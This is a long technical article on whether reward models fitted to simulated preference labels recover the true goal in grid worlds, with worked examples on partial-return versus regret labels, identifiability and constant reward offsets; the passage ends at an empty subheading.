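# Can reward models trained on simulated preferences recover the goal in grid-world navigation?

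## How a reward is learned from simulated preferences, and what recovering the goal means

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each move, and the function that assigns it defines the task. For many tasks this function is hard to write by hand, and agents tend to exploit any mistakes in it. An alternative is to learn the function from comparisons. A labeller compares two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and marks the better one. A learning algorithm fits a function, called the reward model, to many of these labels, and the agent then trains on the reward model instead of a hand-written reward.

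Simulated preferences let experimenters check directly whether the reward model is right, which they can't do when the labellers are people because nobody knows exactly what those people wanted. The experimenter writes down a true reward and has a program use it to label the segments. The learner never sees the true reward, but the experimenter uses it at the end to score the agent.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested their method with simulated preferences as well as those of human contractors. The simulated preferences came from a "synthetic oracle" that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 oracle labels performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels it performed slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward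 function gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually leads to high reward. On the Atari games Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained with the oracle's labels never matched those trained on the true reward.

When an agent falls short in experiments with robots or Atari games, it is unclear whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning that followed is at fault. In a small grid world, a computer can find the best behaviour for any reward to any desired accuracy, so a shortfall can be attributed to the reward model and the labels it was trained on.

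### A small grid as a decision process

A grid world is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of moves, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and move.

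The example board has nine cells, named as on a chessboard. The goal is c3, and b2 has mud. The numbers after the cell names are explained below.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a3: 9 | b3: 10 | c3: goal |
| a2: 8 | b2: 9 (mud) | c2: 10 |
| a1: 7 | b1: 8 | c1: 9 |

The states are the cells, and the moves are up, down, left and right. Transitions are deterministic, and a move off the board leaves the agent where it was. The reward is +10 for entering the goal, −3 for entering the mud and −1 for every other move. The episode ends at the goal. The discount factor, γ, multiplies a reward t moves ahead by γ^t. Here γ = 1, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The agent starts in any of the eight non-goal cells with equal probability.

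| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a rule that gives the probability of each move in each cell | "go up if there is a cell above, otherwise go right" |
| Return | the sum of (discounted) rewards over an episode | a1, a2, a3, b3, c3 earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7 |
| State value, V(s) | the expected return from cell s under the best policy | V(a2) = 8, by way of a3 and b3 |
| Action value, Q(s, a) | the expected return from making move a in cell s and following the best policy afterwards | Q(a2, right) = −3 + 9 = 6 |
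| Optimal advantage, A(s, a) | Q(s, a) − V(s) | A(a2, right) = 6 − 8 = −2, and A(a2, up) = 0 |

The numbers on the board are the state values. The best move in a cell has an optimal advantage of zero, and any worse move has a negative advantage. Suboptimal policies also have values. For example, the rule in the table's first row takes an agent from b1 up through the mud for a return of 6, while the best policy goes around the mud and earns 8.

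### From the true reward to a scored policy

Much of what follows is modeled on the procedure for grids in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). The procedure starts with pairs of segments of equal length. In the paper's simulated experiments, each segment consists of a random starting cell and three random moves, so every cell on a small board eventually appears. Coverage matters, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong. When they gathered all their labels at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys.

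Next, a program labels each pair of segments, usually by comparing their partial returns, which are the sums of true reward within each segment. It records (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return as one of two mainstream labeling rules. The other is segment regret, the total expected return lost through the moves in a segment. *SP3O* (2026) finds that most existing work uses partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids it, arguing that the resulting labels match human judgments poorly.

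The learner now fits a reward model to the labels, and for that it needs a formula that turns rewards into the probability of a label. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths together. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, let the score be the segment's partial return R, and the result is a logistic function of the difference:

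P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Equal partial returns give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap widens. Fitting means choosing the reward model that minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(segment 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(segment 2 preferred) ]

where (μ₁, μ₂) is the label and the logarithms are natural. The loss is small when the formula gives high probability to the labels that the program in fact produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole operation as logistic regression on reward differences, which is a useful way to remember that the absolute level of either segment's reward plays no part in it.

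Knox and colleagues use value iteration to compute a policy from the reward model alone. Value iteration starts with a guess at each cell's value and repeatedly replaces it with the highest available sum of immediate reward and next cell's value, until the values stop changing. The policy then takes the best move in each cell, choosing at random when moves tie.

Only the last step brings back the true reward, to measure the policy's average return over the starting cells. Since raw returns differ from board to board, the experimenters rescale them so that a policy of uniformly random moves scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1:

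normalised return = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

(The paper's formula has only the best return in the denominator, but an optimal policy is guaranteed to score 1 only if the subtraction is made there too.) They count scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, instead divides by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. That agent may not be optimal, so scores above 1 are possible.

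### One comparison, with numbers

Suppose the program compares two ways of getting from a2 to b3. Segment 1 goes through a3 and has a partial return of −1 − 1 = −2. Segment 2 goes through the mud and has a partial return of −3 − 1 = −4. The program labels segment 1 as better.

Suppose the reward model already has the correct reward of −1 for an ordinary move, and let m be its reward for entering the mud. At first m is also −1, so the model scores both segments equally, the predicted probability of the label is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Lowering m reduces the loss, so the fitting algorithm lowers it. At m = −2, the predicted gap is 1, the probability is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. At the true value, m = −3, the gap is 2, the probability is 0.881, and the loss is 0.127.

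Whether the fitting stops at the true value of m depends on how the program labels the segments. A noiseless program marks segment 1 as better every time, so the loss keeps falling as m drops past the true value. At m = −10 the loss is about 0.0001, and no finite m minimizes it. In practice, m stops falling because the training run ends or because a penalty discourages large magnitudes. The learned reward ranks mud below dry ground but is a poor measure of how much worse mud is.

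A stochastic program treats the logistic formula as a set of odds and draws each label at random. With a true gap of 2 it picks segment 1 in about 88 cases out of 100 and segment 2 in the other 12. Those 12 now punish exaggeration. At m = −10 each of them carries a loss of about 9, and the average over all the labels is 1.07, against 0.365 at m = −3, where the average reaches its minimum. (The minimum is above zero because nobody can predict a coin toss, so a perfect reward model still has a positive loss.)

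Noisy preference labels can carry more information about a reward than noiseless ones. If mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between two options grows, exactly as the logistic formula describes, their frequency reveals the size of the gap, whereas noiseless labels reveal only the order of the options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result.

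Knowing how outcomes rank is sometimes not enough to choose the best action. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe move with reward 0 and a risky one that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The agent should take the risk if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. Noiseless labels based on partial return are the same in both cases, because they only rank winning above the safe move and the safe move above losing.

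Stochastic labels do differ between the cases, but the difference may be very hard to detect. The program ranks safety above winning about once in 8,100 comparisons when a win is worth 9, and about once in 59,900 when it is worth 11. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish those rates, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes unlimited data. If every reward is divided by 10 before labelling, however, winning beats safety in 71% of comparisons in the first case and 75% in the second, a difference that about a thousand labels can reveal. The reward scale in the labelling program is therefore an experimental setting, and a result that holds at one scale may fail at another.

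Experimenters control the randomness of the labels in different ways. Lee and colleagues multiply the partial returns by a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0 both labels are equally likely, and as β approaches infinity the labels become noiseless. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the labelling reward until the mean preference probability over its evaluation trajectories is 0.9. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) also draws its labels from the logistic formula, but for single moves it uses optimal advantages in place of rewards.

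### Three meanings of recovery

Researchers who report that a method "recovered" the reward or the goal can mean quite different things by it.

In the strictest sense, recovering the goal means that the reward model assigns the same number as the true reward to every cell and move. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in principle, unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length, with logistic noise in the preferences, determine the reward of every possible move exactly. Their proof relies on some unusual comparisons, such as one between a single move and no move at all, which shows whether that move's reward is positive or negative. Experiments that pair segments of equal length contain no comparisons of this kind.

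The task rarely requires recovering the exact reward. If every reward on the board is doubled, the goal gives +20, mud gives −6 and other moves give −2. The best route from a1 then has a return of 14 instead of 7. All action values and optimal advantages also double, so the best move in each cell stays the same. An agent trained on the doubled reward behaves perfectly, even though the reward model is wrong everywhere. The labels do change, since the program now marks the dry route as preferred 98% of the time instead of 88%, so the doubled reward fits the original labels less well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that scaling the reward is equivalent to changing the amount of noise in the labels.

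Changes other than doubling can also leave the optimal policies the same. On this board, the reward for entering the mud could be any value below −1, such as −1.5 or −30, without changing them.

That suggests a second meaning of recovery, in which the reward model has the same set of optimal policies as the true reward. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues call a preference model "identifiable" if unlimited labels from it, covering every pair of segments of a given length, always lead to a reward with the right optimal policies. Identifiability is a property of the labelling rule, so a learner with only a few hundred labels may still learn a reward with the wrong optimal policies.

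A learned reward that gives the same optimal policies as the true reward on one board may not do so on another. Suppose entering either a3 or c1 now carries a penalty of 8 on top of the usual penalty of 1. Under the true reward, an agent in a2 should now go through the mud, for a return of 6. An agent that follows a reward model with mud at −30, which gave optimal policies on the old board, goes through a3 instead, for a return of 0. Anyone who wants to reuse a learned reward elsewhere therefore needs something closer to the strict meaning of recovering the goal. Skalse and colleagues show that even small changes in an environment's transitions can remove every guarantee when the reward may depend on the cell a move leads to.

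In the loosest sense, which is the one most experiments measure, a reward model recovers the goal if the policy derived from it earns nearly as much true return as the best policy. On the nine-cell board, the best policy averages 8.75 over the eight starting cells and the random policy averages −16.06. The rule "go up if there is a cell above, otherwise go right" makes a wrong move in b1 but still averages 8.5, for a normalised return of 0.99. An agent that crosses the mud whenever a shortest route to the goal allows it has missed one of the only two features that distinguish this board from an empty one, yet it averages 8.0, for a normalised return of 0.97.

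The random policy scores so low here that an agent can lose an average of about 2.5 points per episode and still meet the 0.9 threshold, and a trip through the mud loses 2. A near-optimal score on such a board is good evidence that the agent has learned where the goal is, but weak evidence about smaller features of the reward. How weak depends on how many points an agent loses by wandering aimlessly. Some researchers measure a distance between the two reward functions instead of comparing policies, but this method also has problems.

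### Three things called bias

"Bias" is also ambiguous here. In the statistical sense, it is a constant added to every move's reward, like the intercept or "bias term" of a linear model. When the segments being compared are the same length, this constant cancels out of the formula, so the labels cannot determine it. But it can change which policy is best when episodes may end after different numbers of moves.

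Christiano and colleagues knew that their labels did not determine the "position" of the rewards, so they normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero. They also removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. Their stated reason was that the end of an episode gives the agent a hint about the task, but the change also removed the conditions in which a constant offset in the rewards does harm.

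People also speak of biasing an agent towards part of the board with an added term, a reward that depends on the cell or the move, such as a bonus of 1 for entering a3. A designer may include this term to guide the agent, or a reward model may learn it by accident from a small set of labels. Unlike an offset, it changes the comparison between segments that collect different amounts of it, so labels can in principle reveal it.

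Labellers can also be biased, meaning that they make systematic errors. One of the simulated labellers in *B-Pref* undervalues earlier moves, giving each move in a segment 0.9 times the weight of the move after it. The segments a2, b2, b3 and a1, a2, b2 each contain one muddy move and one dry move, so both have a partial return of −4. This labeller scores the first segment, which has the mud at the start, at −3.7 and the second, which has it at the end, at −3.9. It therefore picks the first every time, and collecting more labels would repeat the error.

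Random errors do less harm, but they still distort the sizes of the learned reward gaps. Another labeller in the benchmark follows the true reward but reverses one label in ten. Given enough labels for a pair, the majority is still right. But under the logistic formula, a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time implies a gap of 2.2, whether the true gap is 1 or 20. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested had no information about the labeller's errors, and they often did poorly on the benchmark's robot tasks when the labels could be wrong.

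## Random delivery grids: how often the goal is recovered

A single small board can show how recovery fails, but not how often. Knox and colleagues (2022) generated 100 random boards and ran the whole procedure on each, once with labels based on partial return and once with labels based on segment regret.

### The delivery boards

The boards come from the delivery domain, in which a van drives to a destination one cell at a time. Arriving ends the episode with a reward of +50, and hitting a sheep ends it with −50. Any other move has a reward of −1 on a white road and −2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 to the reward and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay on the board, and a coin can raise the reward for a white cell to 0 but never above it. A van that drives into a house or off the board stays put and gets the reward for the surface it is standing on. Episodes start in any non-terminal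 cell with equal probability.

Knox and colleagues varied the size, layout and rewards of the 100 random boards. Each board is 5, 6 or 10 cells high and 3, 6, 10 or 15 wide, with exactly one destination. Up to 30% of the cells end the episode in failure, as a sheep does. Others are mildly bad, like roadblocks, or mildly good, like coins. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50, and entering a failure cell gives −5, −10 or −50. (The appendix swaps these two lists, which would penalize reaching the destination.) Entering a mildly bad cell adds −2, −5 or −10 to the usual negative reward for a move. All transitions are deterministic.

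With some of these reward values, driving to the destination is not the best policy. Suppose the destination is worth 0, and a van ten moves away from it is next to a failure cell worth −5. Driving to the destination earns −9, while entering the failure cell earns −5. A high score on these boards therefore means that the agent does well under the true reward, not necessarily that it reaches the destination.

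The reward model is a weighted sum of features of each move, rather than a separate number for every cell. The delivery task has six features, so the learner only has to find six weights, and whatever it learns about one roadblock applies to all of them.

Both labelling programs received the same pairs of three-move segments. Each reward model was fitted with the formula that matched its labels, so neither model was fitted under a false assumption about the labeller. The stochastic programs used the true reward at its original scale. Value iteration used a discount factor of 0.999, because an agent that never ends its episode would otherwise have a return of minus infinity.

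### Labels from segment regret

Segment regret adds up what each move gives away compared with the best move in the same cell:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)] = −Σ A(s, a)

where the sum runs over the moves in the segment. If transitions are deterministic, the values of the cells in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V(first cell) − (partial return + V(last cell))

The regret preference model puts this quantity into the logistic formula in place of partial return, with the sign reversed because less regret is better. Here are three segments from the nine-cell board:

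| Segment | Partial return | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | −2 | 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0 |
| a3, a2, a1 | −2 | 9 − (−2 + 7) = 4 |
| b1, b2, b3 (through the mud) | −4 | 8 − (−4 + 10) = 2 |

The first two segments, an advance and a retreat, cover the same ground in opposite directions. A program that compares partial returns scores them equally, while a stochastic program that compares regrets chooses the advance 98% of the time. When the choice is between the retreat and the muddy advance, the partial-return program chooses the retreat 88% of the time because the retreat avoids the mud, while the regret program chooses the muddy advance 88% of the time because that segment ends next to the goal.

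The two rules agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same cell and run to the end of the episode. In that case, nothing outside the segments affects how they compare on regret.

Regret labels distinguish driving towards the destination from driving away from it anywhere on the board. A partial-return learner can learn the value of arriving only from segments that enter the destination, and on a 10 by 15 board, at most about one in 50 random three-move segments does.

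They can do so because the labelling program has already solved the board. *SP3O*'s main reservation about the regret model is that it requires evaluators to know or estimate the advantage of each move. The paper proposes an intermediate preference model, based on a version of the action value, that might require less knowledge. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge the regret model's assumption and expect it to hold less well where people lack expertise.

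Regret also makes fitting harder. The regret of a segment under a candidate reward model depends on the best policy for that model, so an exact method would have to solve the board again at every fitting step. Knox and colleagues instead prepare a library of policies and compute how much of each feature an agent following each policy would collect from each cell. For any set of weights, a policy's value is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the best policy in the library is used in place of the optimal one. They remove any policy that is optimal under the true reward so that the library doesn't already contain the answer. The method requires a model of how moves change the agent's position during fitting, while the partial-return learner requires one only afterward. It was also slower, and its loss fluctuated so much that they kept the reward model with the lowest loss instead of the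 last one.

### Boards recovered out of 100

The table shows how many boards ended with a near-optimal policy, meaning one with a normalised return above 0.9. The first two results columns are sums of the counts that Knox and colleagues report.

| Labels | Partial return | Segment regret | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 | 31 | 39 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 | 40 | 22 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 | 66 | 10 |
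| 100 | 80 | 90 | 72 | 2 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 | 83 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 | 87 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 | 88 | 1 |

The paper does not state whether these counts come from noiseless or stochastic labels, but regret had more near-optimal boards at every dataset size with both types of label.

Partial return does well on most boards with 100 labels, but increasing that to 3,000 adds only 11 more boards. At 3,000 labels, only regret succeeds on eight boards and only partial return succeeds on three. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time. The difference is clearer in the returns. A paired test on normalised returns, with anything below −1 counted as −1, finds no significant difference at 3 labels but a significant one in favour of regret at every larger number of labels, with p-values below 0.03 for both noiseless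 and stochastic labels.

Three labels are sometimes enough because some boards are easy. If the possible proportions of failure cells were equally likely, about a third of the boards have none, and an episode on these boards can end only when the agent reaches the destination. A reward model that penalizes moves will usually send the agent to the destination on them, even if most of its other weights are wrong. The 0.9 threshold is also even easier to meet on large boards without failure cells than on the nine-cell board, because an agent there can waste 20 points per episode and still count as near-optimal. The threshold is harder to meet on boards with many failure cells, because a random policy soon hits one.

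Knox and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 and released their code, but no independent rerun of the 100 boards seems to have appeared by 2026. The closest thing to a replication is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which fits both preference models to human labels from the delivery domain.

### Longer segments

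The segment length of three moves was arbitrary, so Knox and colleagues repeated the test on 30 boards with segments of 1 to 20 moves. Longer segments helped partial return a great deal with noiseless labels, where the rank correlation between segment length and the share of boards with near-optimal results averaged 0.80 over the seven dataset sizes. With stochastic labels, the improvement was smaller and the correlation averaged 0.51. For regret, the correlation was 0.47 with stochastic labels, though the effect was slight, and 0.25 with noiseless labels, which was not significant.

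The three significant results all have a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible for this test with seven dataset sizes. The correlation was therefore positive at every size. With noiseless labels and 20-move segments, partial return caught up with regret and occasionally did slightly better.

Knox and colleagues suggest that longer segments cover more of the board but make it harder to work out which moves led to the label. The comparison is also based on the number of labels, which doesn't account for how much behaviour the labeller sees for each one. A pair of 20-move segments shows the labeller 40 moves, while a pair of single moves shows two.

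The gain for noiseless partial return probably has another cause, which a counterexample in the same paper illustrates. Suppose an agent can leave a cell by an exit with a penalty of 10 or by a two-move route with a penalty of 4 per move. The route is better because its total penalty is 8. If the route's penalty were 6 per move, its total would be 12 and the exit would be better. Noiseless labels on single moves are the same in both cases, because any move along the route beats the exit and the route's moves tie with each other. The learner therefore can't work out which way the agent should leave, however many of these labels it has.

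Two-move segments solve the problem here because they let the program compare the whole route with the exit. But they fail if the route takes three moves, at 3 per move in one case and 4 in the other. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a board for any fixed segment length, using less simple numbers than these. A van on a delivery board faces much the same choice when it can either cross a bad cell or drive around it.

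Stochastic labels do reflect the size of a move's penalty. In the two-move example, the program ranks the exit above a single move along the route about once in 400 comparisons when the move's penalty is 4, and about once in 56 when it is 6. This may be why longer segments mattered less with stochastic labels.

Partial-return labels on single-move segments also give no information about the discount factor, which sets how much the agent should value future rewards. The discount factor multiplies only later rewards, so it does not affect the partial return of one move.

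### Why regret labels are enough in principle

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret preference model is identifiable, with or without noise in the labels. Their proof uses the fact that segment regret is never negative and is zero only if every move in the segment is optimal. Unlimited labels for every pair of segments therefore give a ranking of all segments, with exactly those made up of optimal moves at the top. Any reward model that reproduces the labels must put the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal moves in every cell and the same optimal policies.

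The theorem requires only that the labeller prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose equally often between segments with equal regret. The exact shape of the logistic curve doesn't matter, and the learner doesn't need to know the discount factor.

Partial return has no such fixed point. It ranks highest the segments that collect the most reward, perhaps by reaching the destination, and these don't show what to do ten cells from it.

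The regret model never recovered the goal on all 100 boards. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it would, because it assumes unlimited labels and exact regret. With 3,000 labels, the regret model failed on four boards, and the partial return model succeeded on three of them. Those three boards were evidently learnable, so the regret model may have failed on them because regret was approximated or because the fitting was unstable.

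### Gambles

Noiseless partial-return labels could not show which move was better in the earlier choice between a safe move worth 0 and a risky one that either loses 10 or wins a fixed amount, set at 9 in one version and 11 in the other. Regret labels can, because they depend on the average value of a decision rather than its outcome. If a win is worth 11, the risky move is worth 0.5 on average, so its regret is zero whether the agent wins or loses, and the safe move has a regret of 0.5. If a win is worth 9, the risky move has a regret of 0.5 and the safe move has none. The preferred move changes when a win is worth 10, which is also where the best decision changes.

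This only works if regret is calculated from the expected value of the move. The shorter formula for deterministic boards uses the cell where the agent ended up, so it scores a lucky move as a good one, which is the same weakness partial return has.

Knox and colleagues tested the problem on 5 by 5 boards, with 3,000 labels per board and ten boards for each pair of payoffs. One cell safely ended the episode with a reward of +50. One, two or seven other cells were gambles that ended it in a win or a loss with equal probability. Each ordinary move gave a reward of -1. Regret led to near-optimal policies on every board, with both kinds of label. The last two columns show the number of boards on which partial return led to near-optimal policies.

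| Win / loss | Average value of the gamble | Best choice | Noiseless labels | Stochastic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −50 | −24.5 | the safe cell | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +1,000 / −50 | 475 | a gamble | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| +100 / −1 | 49.5 | whichever is nearer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| +100 / −1,000 | −450 | the safe cell | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Partial return succeeds in the first row because even a win is worth less than the safe cell, so the order of the outcomes is enough to choose correctly. In the third row, it succeeds because the gamble is worth almost exactly as much as the safe cell, which leaves little to get wrong about risk.

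The second and fourth rows are the most informative test because both pairs of payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order: a win, the safe cell, a segment in which the episode does not end, and a loss. Noiseless labels on the same segments would therefore be identical, although the agent should seek out the gamble in one case and avoid it in the other. The learned reward can suit at most one of these cases, and in the experiment it suited neither.

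Stochastic labels seem to do better in the fourth row, but they contain hardly any more information about the stakes. Any two of these outcomes differ by at least 47 points, so the logistic formula reverses their order less than once in a billion billion comparisons. Noise affects only segments that end in the same way, such as two wins that took different numbers of moves, and it affects them equally under both payoffs, so the labels in the two rows come from practically the same distribution. Most likely, fitting produced a cautious reward model in both cases, and caution happened to be right in the fourth row and wrong in the second. A fairer test of stochastic labels would shrink the rewards before labelling.

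### A board with several objectives

The delivery experiments test a reward model by the policy it leads to. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned rewards with the true ones cell by cell. Its simulated labeller has more than one objective and can give four answers: the first segment is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better on a different objective.

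The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 by 5 board and moves or stays put for 20 steps. The target objective gives 1 for each step in the bottom-right corner and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. The top-row objective gives 0 in the top row and 0.1 less for each row further down. A third objective, used in only one version of the experiment, gives −0.5 in cells next to either of two obstacles. The target and top-row objectives are highest in different parts of the board, so many pairs of segments are incomparable.

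The learner had a separate weight for each cell and objective. Its input was the number of visits to each of the 25 cells, summed from "one-hot" features, which are 1 for the agent's current cell and 0 for all others. This lets the reward model represent any pattern of rewards on the board, but nothing it learns about one cell carries over to other cells or to a new board.

All the behaviour came from one fixed exploration policy, which was trained to visit cells it had rarely seen and made a random move 30% of the time for variety. In each of ten runs, Drago and colleagues collected 2,000 segments of 20 steps and drew 5,000 pairs for labelling. They used 3,200 of these pairs for fitting and the rest for testing and deciding when to stop training. They also gave the learner the true value of the parameter that controls how readily the labeller calls two segments incomparable.

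With two objectives, the learner recovered the target objective almost exactly. Averaged over the runs, the learned reward was positive only in the target cell and nearly constant elsewhere. For the top-row objective, the learned reward had the right pattern, falling from row to row, but was shifted by a constant. Every episode on this board lasts 20 steps, so the shift adds the same total to each episode and doesn't change which behavior is best.

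The results were less clean with three objectives. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two objectives, and the top-row objective gained a positive reward in the target cell. This happened because the labelling formula depends only on the sum of the differences between two segments and the spread of those differences around their average.

Suppose one segment is better by 3 on the target objective and equal on the other two, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). The differences (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and spread, so the labeller gives each answer with the same probability in both cases, including "incomparable" 31% of the time. A single rotation of the three objectives can make this kind of swap for every pair of segments at once, so more labels would not help. With two objectives, the sum and spread determine the two differences but not which objective each belongs to. Drago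 and colleagues settled that by matching the learned objectives to the true ones before averaging.

The paper does not report training an agent on the learned rewards, but its theory predicts what would happen. The labels still determine the sum of the three objectives, up to a constant per step, so an agent that weights the learned objectives equally would behave optimally. Doubling the weight on the learned obstacle objective, however, would produce a different mixture of the true objectives than intended, and if the weights were uneven enough, that mixture could reward the agent for doing badly on one of them.

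## A constant added to every reward can reverse the goal

One of the objectives that Drago and colleagues' method learned was off by a constant. This did no harm because every episode had the same length. On a delivery board, the number of moves depends on how the van drives, so the same kind of error can teach the van to drive around forever or to crash.

### Why the constant cancels

Suppose a reward model gives every move its true reward plus a constant c. A segment of n moves with a partial return of R then scores R + nc. Both segments in a pair have n moves, so the gap between their scores is

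(R₁ + nc) − (R₂ + nc) = R₁ − R₂

The logistic formula uses only this gap, so the label probabilities and the cross-entropy loss are the same for any c. Noisy labels don't help identify c, because it has already cancelled out of the gap. Discounting doesn't help either, since it shrinks c by the same factors in both segments. The constant would affect the gap only if the segments had different lengths, and it would then add c times the difference in length.

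Since changing c has no effect on the loss, the fitted constant depends on the starting weights and the details of the optimiser.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, includes two tasks that isolate the problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode immediately in the second. A program that compares the partial returns of equally long segments would label every pair a tie in both tasks.

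### One board, three behaviours

In an example board, an ordinary move has a reward of −1 and the move into the goal has a reward of 10. The agent is four moves from the goal and one move from a failure cell, which ends the episode with a reward of −5. Without discounting, the route to the goal has a return of −3 + 10 = 7, entering the failure cell has a return of −5, and wandering loses one point per move. Adding a constant c to every reward adds 4c to the return for reaching the goal, c to the return for entering the failure cell, and c per move to the return for wandering.

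| Offset c | Ordinary move | Goal: 7 + 4c | Failure cell: −5 + c | 100 moves of wandering | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −6 | −13 | −10 | −600 | enter the failure cell |
| −2 | −3 | −1 | −7 | −300 | go to the goal |
| 0 | −1 | 7 | −5 | −100 | go to the goal |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | −3 | 100 | wander forever |

When c is above 1, ordinary moves have a positive reward, and an agent that never finishes collects more than any agent that does. When c is below −4, the penalty per move is so large that the best choice is the quickest exit, which is the failure cell. Yet all four rows fit the labels equally well. A three-move segment that enters the goal on its last move has a partial return of 8, and a segment of three ordinary moves has −3. An offset of 2 raises both by 6, to 14 and 3, so the gap is still 11.

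With an offset above 1, the agent avoids finishing wherever it starts. Negative offsets cause problems first in cells far from the goal, because the agent incurs the extra penalty more times on a longer route. For an agent ten moves from the goal and next to a failure cell, any offset below −2/3 makes failure the better choice. A reward model with an offset of −1 could therefore score well on a small board and badly on a large one.

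Discounting slightly raises the positive offset c at which the agent does better by avoiding the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent beside the goal gets 10 + c by entering it and (c − 1)/(1 − 0.9) = 10(c − 1) by staying away forever. Staying away is better when 9c > 20, so the threshold rises from 1 to 20/9, or about 2.2. The threshold is the same for an agent four moves away, because it can approach the goal first and then stay outside. For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is (11 − 10γ)/γ. At 0.999, the value that Knox and colleagues used on the delivery boards, it is 1.01, so discounting gave them almost no protection against positive offsets.

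The problem disappears with a fixed horizon. Suppose every episode lasts ten moves, and an agent that reaches the goal or the failure cell waits there, at a true reward of zero, until the episode ends. The reward model adds c to the waiting moves as well. Going to the goal then returns 7 + 10c, failing returns −5 + 10c and wandering returns −10 + 10c, so their order is the same for any c. The same is true of any task in which all episodes from a given state have the same length.

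### Fixing the reward after the end

Knox and colleagues repair the problem by treating a finished episode as if it continued in an absorbing state, where every move leads back to the same state. They fix the learned reward there at zero and include segments that end early, so that some of the labelled moves take place after the end. An offset can then no longer apply to every move. It stops cancelling whenever two segments contain different numbers of real moves, as these do:

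| Three-move segment | True partial return | Score with offset c on real moves |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, ordinary, goal | 8 | 8 + 3c |
| ordinary, goal, after the end | 9 | 9 + 2c |
| goal, after the end, after the end | 10 | 10 + c |

The true gap between the last segment and the first is 2, so a stochastic program picks the last in 88% of comparisons. A reward model with offset c gives a gap of 2 − 2c. With an offset of 2, it would predict that the last segment is picked in 12% of comparisons, and a modest number of labels would rule out that offset.

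Noiseless labels only restrict the offset c to a range. If the reward gaps between kinds of move are already right, the consistent preference for arriving early rules out any offset above 1. A lower limit comes from comparing two segments. One enters the failure cell at once and then spends two moves in the absorbing state, for a total of −5 + c. The other makes three ordinary moves, for a total of −3 + 3c. The program labels the ordinary moves as better, so c must be above −1. With any offset between those limits, the agent in the example goes to the goal.

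Skalse and colleagues, whose proof compared making a single move with making none, make the same assumption about rewards after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues point out that the earlier paper doesn't mention how much depends on this assumption.

They found the repair before they understood the problem. Their reward learner was doing badly on human labels, and they suspected that it couldn't learn the cost of petrol, a reward of −1 for each move the van makes. In their data, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the end. So they took segments that ended on the last move, shifted them one or two moves earlier, filled the gap with dummy moves after the end, and paired each shifted segment with its original. They recognised only later that changing the cost of every move amounts to adding a constant.

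#### The test with and without early endings

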